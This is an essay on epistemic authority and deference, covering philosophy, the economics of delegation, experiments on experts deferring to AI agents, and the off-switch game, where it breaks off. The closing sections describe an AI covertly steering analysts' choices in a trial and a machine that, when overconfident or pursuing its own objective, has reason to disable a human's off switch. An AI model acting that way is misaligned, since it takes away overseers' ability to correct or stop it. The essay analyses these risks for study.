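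Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees about preemption but bases it on trust. Parents who trust a babysitter think her trustworthiness gives them a reason not to install cameras. Similarly, someone who trusts a speaker has a reason not to check his word against everything else she knows as a precaution. If he says "trust me" and she does, he can't complain that she ignored the other evidence, though he could if he had only given her some evidence to consider. Keren thinks that when the speaker is an authority, it would also be irresponsible of her to rely on her own weighing of the evidence instead.

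Keren also distinguishes orders from testimony. A law requiring everyone to drive on the left creates a reason to do so that nobody had before. But a doctor who tells a patient that she has a tumour gives her a good reason to believe it only if he has a good reason to believe it himself. An advisor therefore can't make a recommendation correct just by giving it.

Jäger argues in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism* that appeals to trust do not support preemption. Even if Keren is right about what trust involves, the patient still has to find out whether this doctor deserves trust.

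### What the numbers leave open

Lackey replies that a person could follow the expert every time without replacing her own reasons, by giving his opinion enough weight to outweigh hers. In the example, the doctor's record makes his answer 9 times as likely to be right as wrong, and the patient's record makes hers 1.5 times as likely. When they disagree, the odds are therefore 6 to 1 in his favour, which is the 86% from the table. A patient who weighs the two opinions correctly will always side with the doctor, and the fall to 81% comes from weighing them badly.

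By weighing the doctor's judgement against her own, she also learns when his answer is more reliable. When they agree, they are right 54 times out of 58, or 93%, compared with 86% for the doctor when they disagree. If she wants to be at least 90% sure before a risky operation, she should go ahead when they agree and get a second opinion when they don't. If she had adopted his judgement outright, she would have put both cases at 90%. Dormandy argues more generally that a belief based on both an authority's word and one's own reasons can be as likely to be true as one based on the authority's word alone, and in some ways more likely.

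Lackey suggests that an even better policy would be for the patient to follow the doctor except when she is certain that he is wrong or finds what he says highly doubtful. This can work, but it leaves little room for error. When they disagree, the doctor is right six times as often as the patient, so she gains by overriding him only if she is more than six times as likely to do it when she is right as when she is wrong. If she catches half of his six mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of his 36 correct answers, her accuracy rises from 90% to 91.2%. If she wrongly rejects 10% of them, it falls to 89.4%.

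### Which reasons the expert replaces

Zagzebski says a patient may stop regarding a physician as an authority if the physician tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Lackey objects that the patient can reach this conclusion only by weighing the instruction against what she already knows about pills. She adds that preemption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, because it doesn't let the patient weigh one against the other either.

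Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption but agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski can't use the replaced reasons to reject the expert. He compares those reasons to the impression that an object is red when a reliable witness has said that a red lamp is shining on it. The object still looks red, but however vivid the impression, it no longer counts as evidence. The comparison also explains how an expert's claim could even seem absurd to someone who has set her reasons aside, which Lackey had questioned. The reasons still affect how things seem to her, though she should no longer rely on them.

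He argues that an expert has usually already considered the layperson's evidence and judged it better than she can. If she adds it to the expert's verdict, she either counts it twice or corrects the expert's reasoning with worse reasoning. The argument applies only to the kind of evidence the expert is trained to judge, and only if she has no reason to think she knows something the expert doesn't. A doctor can't overrule a patient about whether she is in pain. By the same reasoning, a saver needn't defer to her firm about what she wants the money for.

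She may also use logic, knowledge from other fields and the opinions of other people. Grundmann thinks that 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time, and who all independently reach the same answer, can outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. Six people as reliable as the patient are enough, because their combined odds of being right are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, against the doctor's 9 to 1.

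So the patient can reject the 4,000 pills because she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. But Grundmann accepts that following the prescription could be rational if she lived in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion. He allows that she might need to consult more physicians first when her life is at stake, though such a community may have no others.

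He defends this by pointing out that correct expert judgements can also seem absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks one, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another with nothing behind it and offers to let her switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises their chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Someone who rejected any advice that seemed absurd would reject the correct advice to switch.

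The dispute with Lackey depends largely on whether the layperson has anything to add. In the table, the patient's errors were independent of the doctor's, so her disagreement was a sign that he might be wrong. If he has already taken account of everything she knows, he is right 90% of the time whether or not she agrees, so she gains nothing by weighing his judgement against her own.

### The predatory expert

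Lackey raised a harder problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). Some experts use the trust their position gives them as cover for abusing the people who rely on them. Her main example is Larry Nassar, the team doctor of the American women's gymnastics team, who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women while pretending to treat them. A patient who has set aside all her own reasons about what counts as proper treatment has no basis for recognising that such a doctor is abusing her.

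Lackey raises the problem against the modified versions of preemption too. Grundmann's version lets a patient consider what other people think of her doctor, which would often expose a fraud. But Jäger (2024) reports in *False Authorities* that coaches and colleagues thought highly of Nassar and regularly sent him patients. One patient told the court that Nassar had also deceived her mother, who was present at every appointment.

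Jäger replies that Nassar was an expert but never a genuine authority for his victims. Jäger holds that an authority must be able to help people reach the truth and must reliably do so, whereas Nassar systematically deceived his patients about which treatments were appropriate. The theory therefore never implied that they should defer to him. That seems right about who deserves deference, but it doesn't help a patient who has to judge by what she can see at the time.

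Two other defences of preemption try to limit the harm a bad authority can do. Hexsel argues that people can accept a narrower form of preemption without becoming vulnerable to predatory authorities. Maslov (2022), in *Epistemic Autonomy, Authority and Trust*, defends Zagzebski by proposing that people reflect on how an authority has behaved, instead of checking what it says, and withdraw their trust if it has broken the rules. Because they withdraw trust only after the misconduct, this does less to protect a patient who has already been harmed than to protect later patients.

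Weighing an advisor's judgement doesn't fully protect you either. Lackey wants people to treat experts as advisors and judge them partly by how clearly they explain, how well they listen and how open-minded they are. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a skilled manipulator may do well on all of these.

### How likely a predator has to be

Suppose the doctor in the earlier example is hostile with probability *q*, in which case he always gives the wrong answer, and is otherwise right 90% of the time. If the patient follows him, she is right with probability 0.9(1 − *q*), which is better than the 60% she gets on her own as long as *q* is below 1/3. On ordinary questions where every mistake is equally bad, she therefore does better by following him even if there is a 30% chance that he is always wrong.

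A hostile advisor can do much more harm than an ordinary mistake, which lowers the limit on *q*, the chance that the doctor is hostile, as the trap behind the door did. Suppose an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and following a hostile doctor does *k* units. Compared with deciding alone, following an honest doctor reduces her average harm by 0.3, and following a hostile one increases it by *k* − 0.4. By the same rule as for the doors, she does better by following the doctor only if *q* is below 0.3/(*k* − 0.1). With *k* = 1 this limit is 1/3 again, but with *k* = 10 it is only 3%.

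Now suppose she follows the doctor unless something seems grossly wrong, in which case she decides for herself. She catches 90% of hostile advice and mistakenly rejects 5% of honest advice.

| Cost of hostile advice (*k*) | Follow without question if *q* is below | Follow unless grossly wrong if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | 3% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 2.8% |

The top right figure is probably too generous, because advice that does only ordinary harm is hard to recognise as hostile. With *k* = 10, being alert in this way is better than following the doctor without question if the chance that he is hostile exceeds about 1 in 580. She loses very little by being alert when the doctor is honest, since she rarely rejects his advice and sometimes decides correctly when she does.

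Quigley reaches a similar conclusion about obeying the law. He argues that outcomes are likely to be better if people obey out of an automatic habit, which they can still break when they have reason to, than if they rule out their own reasons altogether.

But alertness protects her only if she can recognise the harm. If a predator disguises his conduct so well that she catches only 10% of it, alertness raises the limit for *k* = 10 from 3.0% to just 3.2%. It then makes little difference whether she weighs his advice or lets it replace her judgement, and she needs protection that doesn't depend on her judging the treatment, such as a rule that a second clinician must be in the room.

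### What happens to her understanding

Even an honest and accurate authority can leave a person with correct answers she doesn't understand. Jäger prefers what he calls a Socratic authority, whom people consult largely to understand the subject better. A Socratic doctor would show the patient how much her worry about the anaesthetic should count, given her age and the alternatives, rather than ask her to discard it. She could then use the same reasoning in a later decision without him.

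Preemption has an especially odd result when the patient and doctor already agree. If the patient has a sound argument for the operation and the doctor then recommends it, she is supposed to set her argument aside and rely on his word alone. Grundmann accepts this, arguing that it is always safer to rely on the expert because the patient may have reached the right answer by luck.

He also argues that she can defer to the doctor and still come to understand. She first believes the doctor and then, as an exercise, tries to work out why the doctor is right. If her reasoning regularly leads her to the answers the doctor has already given, she has become an expert and can rely on her own reasoning from then on. This would suit a medical student who sees many similar cases and hears the answers. A patient facing one operation may never become an expert, but she also has less use for the skill.

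Lackey worries about people who never weigh an authority's judgement against anything else. Someone who relies wholly on an authority has no need to look for other evidence or listen to opposing views. If she later stops trusting the authority, she will have very little to go on.

### The value of deciding for oneself

So far we have considered only whether the patient gets the right answer. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff raised a different concern, that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy (Gur, 2024, *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*). He thought people have a duty to decide for themselves what they ought to do. They may do what someone else tells them, but not simply because they were told to. On this view, being right 90% of the time would not justify an authority.

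Raz gives autonomy a smaller role. His independence condition is met when getting a matter right is more important than deciding it oneself. One way to apply it is to put a value on deciding. By following the doctor, the patient avoids 0.3 mistakes per question on average. If avoiding a mistake is worth 10 to her, she should decide for herself only if doing so is worth more than 3. The case for deference then gets stronger as mistakes become more serious or the gap in knowledge widens. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening found that people give up money to keep control of decisions, though this doesn't settle whether they are right to.

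This calculation is misleading for some decisions, because who makes the choice affects how good the result is. If part of what makes a marriage good is that the couple chose each other, a matchmaker who pairs the same two people can't provide that part, however well he knows them.

In the strongest reply to Wolff, Zagzebski argues that believing on authority follows from autonomy. A person who governs herself conscientiously will notice that some people are more likely to reach the truth than she is, and if she then refuses to rely on them, she is ignoring her own best judgement. A patient who compares surgeons, picks one and does what he says has exercised her autonomy in choosing him. Planning the operation herself would make her more self-reliant, but Zagzebski distinguishes self-reliance from autonomy.

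This reply works best when the person's reasons for choosing the authority don't come from the authority. Lackey points out that a woman raised in an insular group, such as a cult or a white supremacist community, may sincerely judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection better than anything she could work out alone. She would pass Zagzebski's second test, but only because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. The person must also remain able to reconsider her choice of authority. If someone promises at twenty to obey a guru for life and can never reconsider, her promise may have been autonomous, but it does little to make the next fifty years of obedience autonomous.

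## Keeping the last word in practice

A patient who is free to refuse an operation has formal authority over it. But if she can't tell her doctor's good proposals from bad ones, she may approve them all, which gives the doctor the real authority.

### Approving what she cannot judge

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out when this happens. Suppose the owner of a chain of cafés wants to open one more, and she and her manager both investigate possible sites. The sites all look alike until somebody investigates, and some would lose a great deal of money. The owner has probability *S* of learning what every site is worth, and the manager has probability *A*. Her favourite site would earn her *V*. His favourite, perhaps one near his home, is worth *W* to him. On average, his favourite would earn her α*V*, and hers would be worth β*W* to him. The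 fractions α and β are closer to 1 the more their aims agree.

An owner who has learned the facts picks her own favourite, whatever the manager suggests. If only the manager knows the facts, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. It earns her α*V* on average, whereas a site she picked blindly could ruin her. If neither has learned anything, they open nothing. Before the costs of investigating, the owner can therefore expect

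*SV* + (1 − *S*)*A*α*V*,

and the manager can expect

*S*β*W* + (1 − *S*)*AW*.

The owner always has the right to decide, but the manager's choice goes ahead with probability (1 − *S*)*A*. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is the best she can do when she knows nothing. Her right to refuse is still useful if some of the sites he might propose would lose her money, because she can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal isn't one of them.

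She could also investigate more, but then the manager would investigate less. His knowledge only affects the outcome when she has none, because otherwise she overrules him. He therefore investigates up to the point where

(1 − *S*)*W* = the marginal cost of raising *A*.

Suppose *A* = 0.9(1 − *S*), so he learns the facts 90% of the time if she never looks. Let *V* = 100, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| Owner learns the facts | Manager learns the facts | Manager's favourite goes ahead | Nothing opens | Owner's expected gain | Her gain if he has the right to decide |
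|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 72 | 72 |
| 30% | 63% | 44% | 26% | 65 | 68 |
| 60% | 36% | 14% | 26% | 72 | 73 |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 9% | 91 | 85 |

An owner who learns the facts 30% of the time does worse than one who never looks, even before counting the time she spends. She takes control of some decisions, but the manager discovers so much less that they often open nothing. In this example, supervision leaves her better off only if she learns the facts more than 61% of the time. The result depends on how well their aims agree, and if the manager's favourite earned her only half as much as her own, any amount of supervision would leave her better off.

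The last column shows an owner who gives the manager the right to decide. She can no longer overrule him, so he works harder, investigating until (1 − β*S*)*W* equals his marginal cost. The column holds her own effort fixed, although she would have less reason to investigate. Delegating helps her when she knows a moderate amount and hurts her when she knows nearly everything. Aghion and Tirole predict that companies will keep control of the activities they know best from experience.

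A manager whom the owner can overrule may also withhold information that would help her investigate. If she learns more, she will impose her own favourite more often. That benefits him only if β is greater than *A*, that is, if he expects more from her choice than from relying on what he finds out himself. In the 30% row, β is 0.5 and *A* is 0.63, so he tells her nothing. If he had the right to decide, he would gain by telling her, because her findings could then only help him.

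The model also suggests that she should first hand over the decisions where her loss from the manager getting his way is smallest relative to his loss from her getting hers. Her loss is (1 − α)*V*, and his is (1 − β)*W*. Aghion and Tirole give the example of employees' clothes and hairstyles, which matter far more to the employees than to the employer.

All this applies to finding good options, where nobody knows the right choice in advance, but not to misconduct that both sides would recognise, such as embezzlement. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checks make an agent behave better in that case. An owner might therefore audit the manager's expenses closely but leave him alone when he is looking for sites.

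### When there is too much to read

An owner with forty cafés has less time for each decision than one with four, so she learns the facts less often and approves more proposals that aren't best for her. Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, by which time they usually have to approve it.

Some users of AI agents are already overloaded in this way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which may save attention but leaves the tools partly in control of what employees look at.

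It is less clear that supervision makes an AI agent lazy, since an agent has no obvious reason to save effort. But an agent can still gain real authority through the work it does before anyone reviews it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to companies that use AI to support decisions. Managers may keep the formal right to sign off while the system proposes the options and describes the trade-offs between them.

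### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, a trial of how much experts control their own analysis when they work with its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic questions the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. The participants estimated the effect of an advisory programme on farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or end it. The task took about an hour, and the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 (Cornelißen 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*).

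*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices that each participant had to make, each between two defensible options. They could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. They could compare farms by adjusting for differences in level or by using difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. They also had to decide whether to assess every farm in the cooperative or only those in the programme, and how to weight the data.

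For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the participant's agent would favour, and another toss did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had instructions, hidden from the participants, to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

The coin toss was unrelated to the merits of the options, so an agent with no influence would have matched the participant's choice about half the time, but the actual figure was 86%. Without the coin toss, agreement might only have meant that analysts and agents both recognised the better option. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the figure for each choice, and Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports how often participants dropped a view they had already stated and what they recommended.

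| What Herdagdelen and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Participant chose the agent's option, all four choices | 86% |
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| How to compare farms | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | 81% |
| Participant dropped a stated view when the agent disagreed | 60% |
| Participant dropped a stated view when the agent agreed | 6% |
| Participant recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured it | 54% |
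| Participant recommended extending the programme when the agent opposed it | 36% |

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation than on the analysis, and the evidence that it influenced the recommendation is weaker. In the main statistical model, the agent's lean changed recommendations by 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). If the agent had no influence, chance would produce an effect at least this large in the same direction about 7% of the time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the test is one-sided and that the p-value was 0.037 before adjustment for participants' characteristics. The agent may also have led people to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate, but that 23-point effect was more uncertain still (*p* = 0.110).

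The agent had a weaker direct effect on the recommendation, but an agent can also affect a conclusion through choices about method, even if the expert draws the conclusion herself. When participants made their recommendation, they had an estimate of the programme's effect and a threshold to compare it with, a productivity gain of 3–4%. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, most of which had gone the agent's way. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

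When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. On the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these participants about as much as the rest. People therefore can't rely on their impression of having decided for themselves to tell whether they are deferring too much.

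That doesn't prove the participants were unaware of the influence. People explaining why they chose a method usually give its advantages without saying who pointed them out. The participants also recalled most of their decisions accurately. Some may have found the agent's case convincing, while others may have gone along with it because the choice didn't seem worth an argument. The trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

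### How much weight the trial can bear

With only 50 participants, the trial could reliably detect a very large effect, like the one on the four choices, but not a moderate one, like the one on the recommendation. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* reports that Anthropic acknowledged two limits: the trial covered a single task, and the researchers deliberately set up the agents to favour one side. An agent that mentioned both options and left the choice open would probably have less influence.

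Both options were always defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in itself. An analyst with no strong preference saves time and loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The trial measures how far people let the agent settle such choices, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted bad suggestions.

Cornelißen points out that Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Early results could have influenced the plan, but that is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points on the four choices. A more general concern is that Anthropic was studying its own product. The company may prefer to present its agents as capable, or as safe, and the result could be taken as evidence for their capability and against their safety. Researchers elsewhere would need to repeat the trial with other agents and tasks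 before anyone treats 86% as typical.

Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. But Mediafax reports that the 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. If it explains part of it, an analyst who refused all help to keep control could be more likely to make serious errors.

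Analysts who all use a model with the same lean will tend to err in the same direction, whereas if each defers to a different human colleague, the colleagues' leans may partly cancel out. Better instructions may not solve this. Park compared an openly available model before and after its developer trained it towards particular values, and found that the training made it much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it good reason to. The leading commercial models Park tested were at least comparably rigid. A company that uses such a model can change the instructions and the workflow but not the training.

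### Accepting answers that are wrong

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments reported in their paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 1,372 people attempted puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

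Participants could ask a chatbot for help with puzzles. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. People accepted about 93% of its right answers and, according to *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026), 80% of its wrong ones.

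In the terms used earlier for checking advice, *r* was 0.93 and *d* was 0.2. People were only about 1.16 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so their checking added little to what the chatbot told them. Those who consulted it may have been stuck, and they had much less at stake in an arithmetic puzzle than they would in surgery. Still, checking these answers took little expertise, since people only had to add a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat to see that the total was $1.20, not $1.10.

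Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing did not eliminate the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi found something similar in July 2026, in a study that TecnoAndroid describes. They gave 3,132 people difficult questions and the option of saying "I don't know". People chose that option much less often when they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI system. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the suggestion, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

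### Keeping control at a cost

People also make the opposite mistake and keep decisions they should hand over. Participants did this in Fehr, Herz and Wilkening's *The Lure of Authority*, where they played a game like Aghion and Tirole's for real money. Those who kept the right to decide also put more effort into finding good projects than would have maximised their earnings, while many subordinates put in less than would have maximised theirs. The café owner's manager might therefore do even less research than the formula predicts, so the owner would lose more by keeping the decision.

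People who keep a decision may value control for its own sake, or they may simply expect too little of the other party. Bartling, Fehr and Herz separated these explanations in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They first asked each participant for the minimum effort the other party would have to make for her to delegate. At that minimum, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up, and each alternative amounts to a lottery with known odds and prizes. They later offered her the same two lotteries with no decision attached and asked what sure payment she would accept in place of each.

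A participant who cared only about money would value both lotteries equally. On average, participants placed a value about 17% higher on the lottery they would have got by delegating, which means they had been demanding that much extra to give up the decision. This preference is not necessarily an error. But a person who is willing to give up a few pounds to keep control in a laboratory should still ask how much she would give up to keep control when choosing a surgeon.

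Experiments on "algorithm aversion" found a similar reluctance towards statistical models. In the main experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. Mistakes seemed to make them lose confidence in the model more quickly than in a person.

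The same researchers found a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In that case, keeping a little formal authority led people to give the model a lot of real authority, and they made better forecasts as a result.

Later studies found that aversion was far from universal. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical advice, telling some it came from an algorithm and others it came from a person. Ordinary participants relied more on the advice when told it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters discounted the advice and were less accurate as a result. Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and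 don't think the task calls for personal treatment. The older findings are therefore a poor guide to how people will treat AI systems as they improve.

### When each mistake appears

Someone can make both mistakes about the same decision. A manager might refuse to let an AI system decide anything and then approve nearly everything it proposes. She would bear the delay and effort of keeping formal authority but have very little real authority. In the experiments on control, people chose who should have the right to decide, and many kept it. The Anthropic trial gave experts that right and then measured whose view prevailed. None of these experiments followed the same people through both stages, so they don't show how often people make both mistakes.

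People seem more likely to reject advice when they can see the advisor's errors or already have a confident opinion. Dietvorst's participants had watched the model make mistakes, and Logg's forecasters were professionals with a record of their own. People are more likely to defer when they form their view during the work and see no sign that the advisor is wrong. Obozrevatel gives this explanation for the Anthropic trial, in which many analysts may not have had a position until the agent offered one. The participants were experts, but nothing during the task could have shown them that the agent's choice was worse.

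Expertise alone doesn't stop people from relying on advice too much or too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions, and on average their diagnoses did not improve. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI system or to a radiologist working alone than to have the two work together.

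In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI system, perhaps because someone who is better at the task is probably also better at judging when to accept help. It tended to worsen results when the AI system was better, which fits the earlier example of the patient and her doctor.

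### Writing down her own view first

The practice with the most direct support is making people commit to an answer before they see the advisor's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other arrangements, making people wait for the AI system's advice and showing it only on request. Their 199 participants were less likely to follow wrong advice under these arrangements than when they were just shown the advice with an explanation. But they liked the most effective arrangements least, so it is doubtful that people would keep using them voluntarily.

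*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the tool's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a judgment first therefore leads people to reject more bad advice but also more good advice, so, like other kinds of checking, it is worth doing mainly where bad advice could do great harm.

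The Anthropic trial is a reason not to expect too much of this practice. Participants who had already stated a view dropped it 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and they sided with the agent 94% of the time when it agreed with them. If the agent had disagreed with them half the time, about 77% of their choices would have ended up on its side, which is lower than the 86% for all choices but still far above 50%. These participants may also have held stronger opinions than the rest, which could account for some or all of the gap between 77% and 86%.

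The trial didn't test the practice directly, because Herdagdelen and colleagues didn't randomly assign participants to record a view or not. But it may be closer to ordinary work with an AI agent than the earlier experiments were. Fogliato's radiologists saw a tool's findings on an X-ray, whereas the analysts spent an hour with an agent that could argue back and was writing their code. Writing down their own view may be enough to make people question an answer given without reasons, but not enough to keep a well-argued case for the other side from changing their minds.

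A good argument should sometimes change the participant's mind. But the coin toss decided which side she heard argued, and she would nearly always have kept her view if the coin had landed the other way. Before changing her mind, she can ask for an equally strong case for the option she started with, ideally from an advisor that doesn't know which option she prefers.

Her written views also let her measure how often she defers, which the analysts' accounts often did not show. Suppose she records 40 views over a year, the advisor disagrees with 20 of them, and she gives way in 18. If the advisor has a long record of being right, deferring this often may be sensible. If the questions have no clear answers and she has never checked its record, she has probably given it more real authority than she intended.

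Asking for explanations is less reliable than it sounds. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the maze-solving experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), explanations helped when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. A persuasive paragraph about the best way to measure farm productivity is much harder to check than a highlighted path through a maze.

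People can also settle some of the choices before the advisor begins. In the Anthropic trial, the threshold for recommending the programme was fixed in advance, and according to Mediafax, the researchers gave this as one reason the agent had less influence on the recommendation. The cooperative could also have chosen the measure of productivity and the farms to cover before anyone opened the data. People can only do this for choices they can foresee, but it takes far less time than reading everything the agent produces.

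## Taking the decision back, and handovers that cannot be undone

A person who has handed over a decision can often take it back. If a café owner lets her manager choose the next site, she can still refuse to sign the lease. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority always stays at the top because a boss can overturn any decision a subordinate makes, so the subordinate has authority only as long as the boss allows it.

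The owner can promise not to interfere, but no court will enforce that promise, so she will keep it only if breaking it would cost her more than keeping it. Suppose the manager finds a site in 90% of years if he trusts her to accept whatever he proposes, and in 50% of years if he expects her to reject the sites she dislikes. Of the sites he finds, 70% would earn her 100 and the rest would lose her 40. She earns an average of about 52 a year by accepting everything and 35 by rejecting the bad sites, so the promise is worth about 17 a year.

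But when he proposes a bad site, she can save 40 by breaking the promise. If he never trusts her again, she then loses 17 in every later year they work together, so she should keep her word only if she expects at least another 2.3 years with him. If a site would lose her 200, she would have to expect almost 12 more years. The manager can therefore rely on borrowed authority only for small decisions.

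Her temptation to overrule the manager also depends on what she knows. An owner who can't recognise a bad site until the café has opened has no reason to overrule him beforehand, so her promise is easier to keep. If she wanted to bind herself completely, she could sell him the café.

In the standard model, the saver gained from delegating only because she couldn't change the advisor's choice afterwards. The power to take a decision back reduces that gain, but it also limits the harm a badly chosen advisor can do. A café manager normally can't take this power away from the owner, but a sufficiently capable machine might be able to.

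### A machine that can disable its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that has a plan and a person who can turn the machine off. The machine moves first. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the switch, turn itself off for a payoff of zero, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to let it continue or switch it off. The machine's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

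Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the machine acts immediately, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits and she judges perfectly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 6. A machine that shares her goals will therefore not disable the switch.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

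0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If she flipped a coin, waiting would be worth 1, and the machine would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random shutdown to a lightning strike. It gives the machine no information about the plan, whereas a competent person's decision to stop the machine is evidence that the plan is bad.

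If the machine estimates a probability *p* that the plan is good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. So when it would otherwise act, it should wait only if *e*, the person's error rate, is less than 1 − *p*, the machine's estimate of the chance that the plan is bad.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act immediately | Ask someone who is never wrong | Ask someone wrong 10% of the time | Ask someone wrong 30% of the time |
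|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

The more confident the machine is, the fewer people it has reason to consult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether the car was doing it, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would make the journey more dangerous.

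Adults also make mistakes, though probably fewer when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person whose probability of allowing a plan worth *U* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and the person is less reliable when β is higher. With β = 5, she misjudges a plan worth 10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time. A machine therefore has more reason to consult her about important plans than trivial ones.

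This result protects people only if the machine's estimates are sound. Suppose it is 95% sure that each of its plans is good, but only 60% of them are, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. By its own calculation, acting is worth 9 and waiting for her is worth 8.5, so it bypasses her. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5. Overconfidence was already a reason not to delegate a decision to a sincere advisor, and here it would also lead a well-meaning machine to stop her from taking the decision back.

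The machine also has to share her goals. If it pursues a fixed objective of its own, being switched off only stops it from achieving that objective. As Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such a machine has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no instinct for survival.

### When the person knows less than the machine

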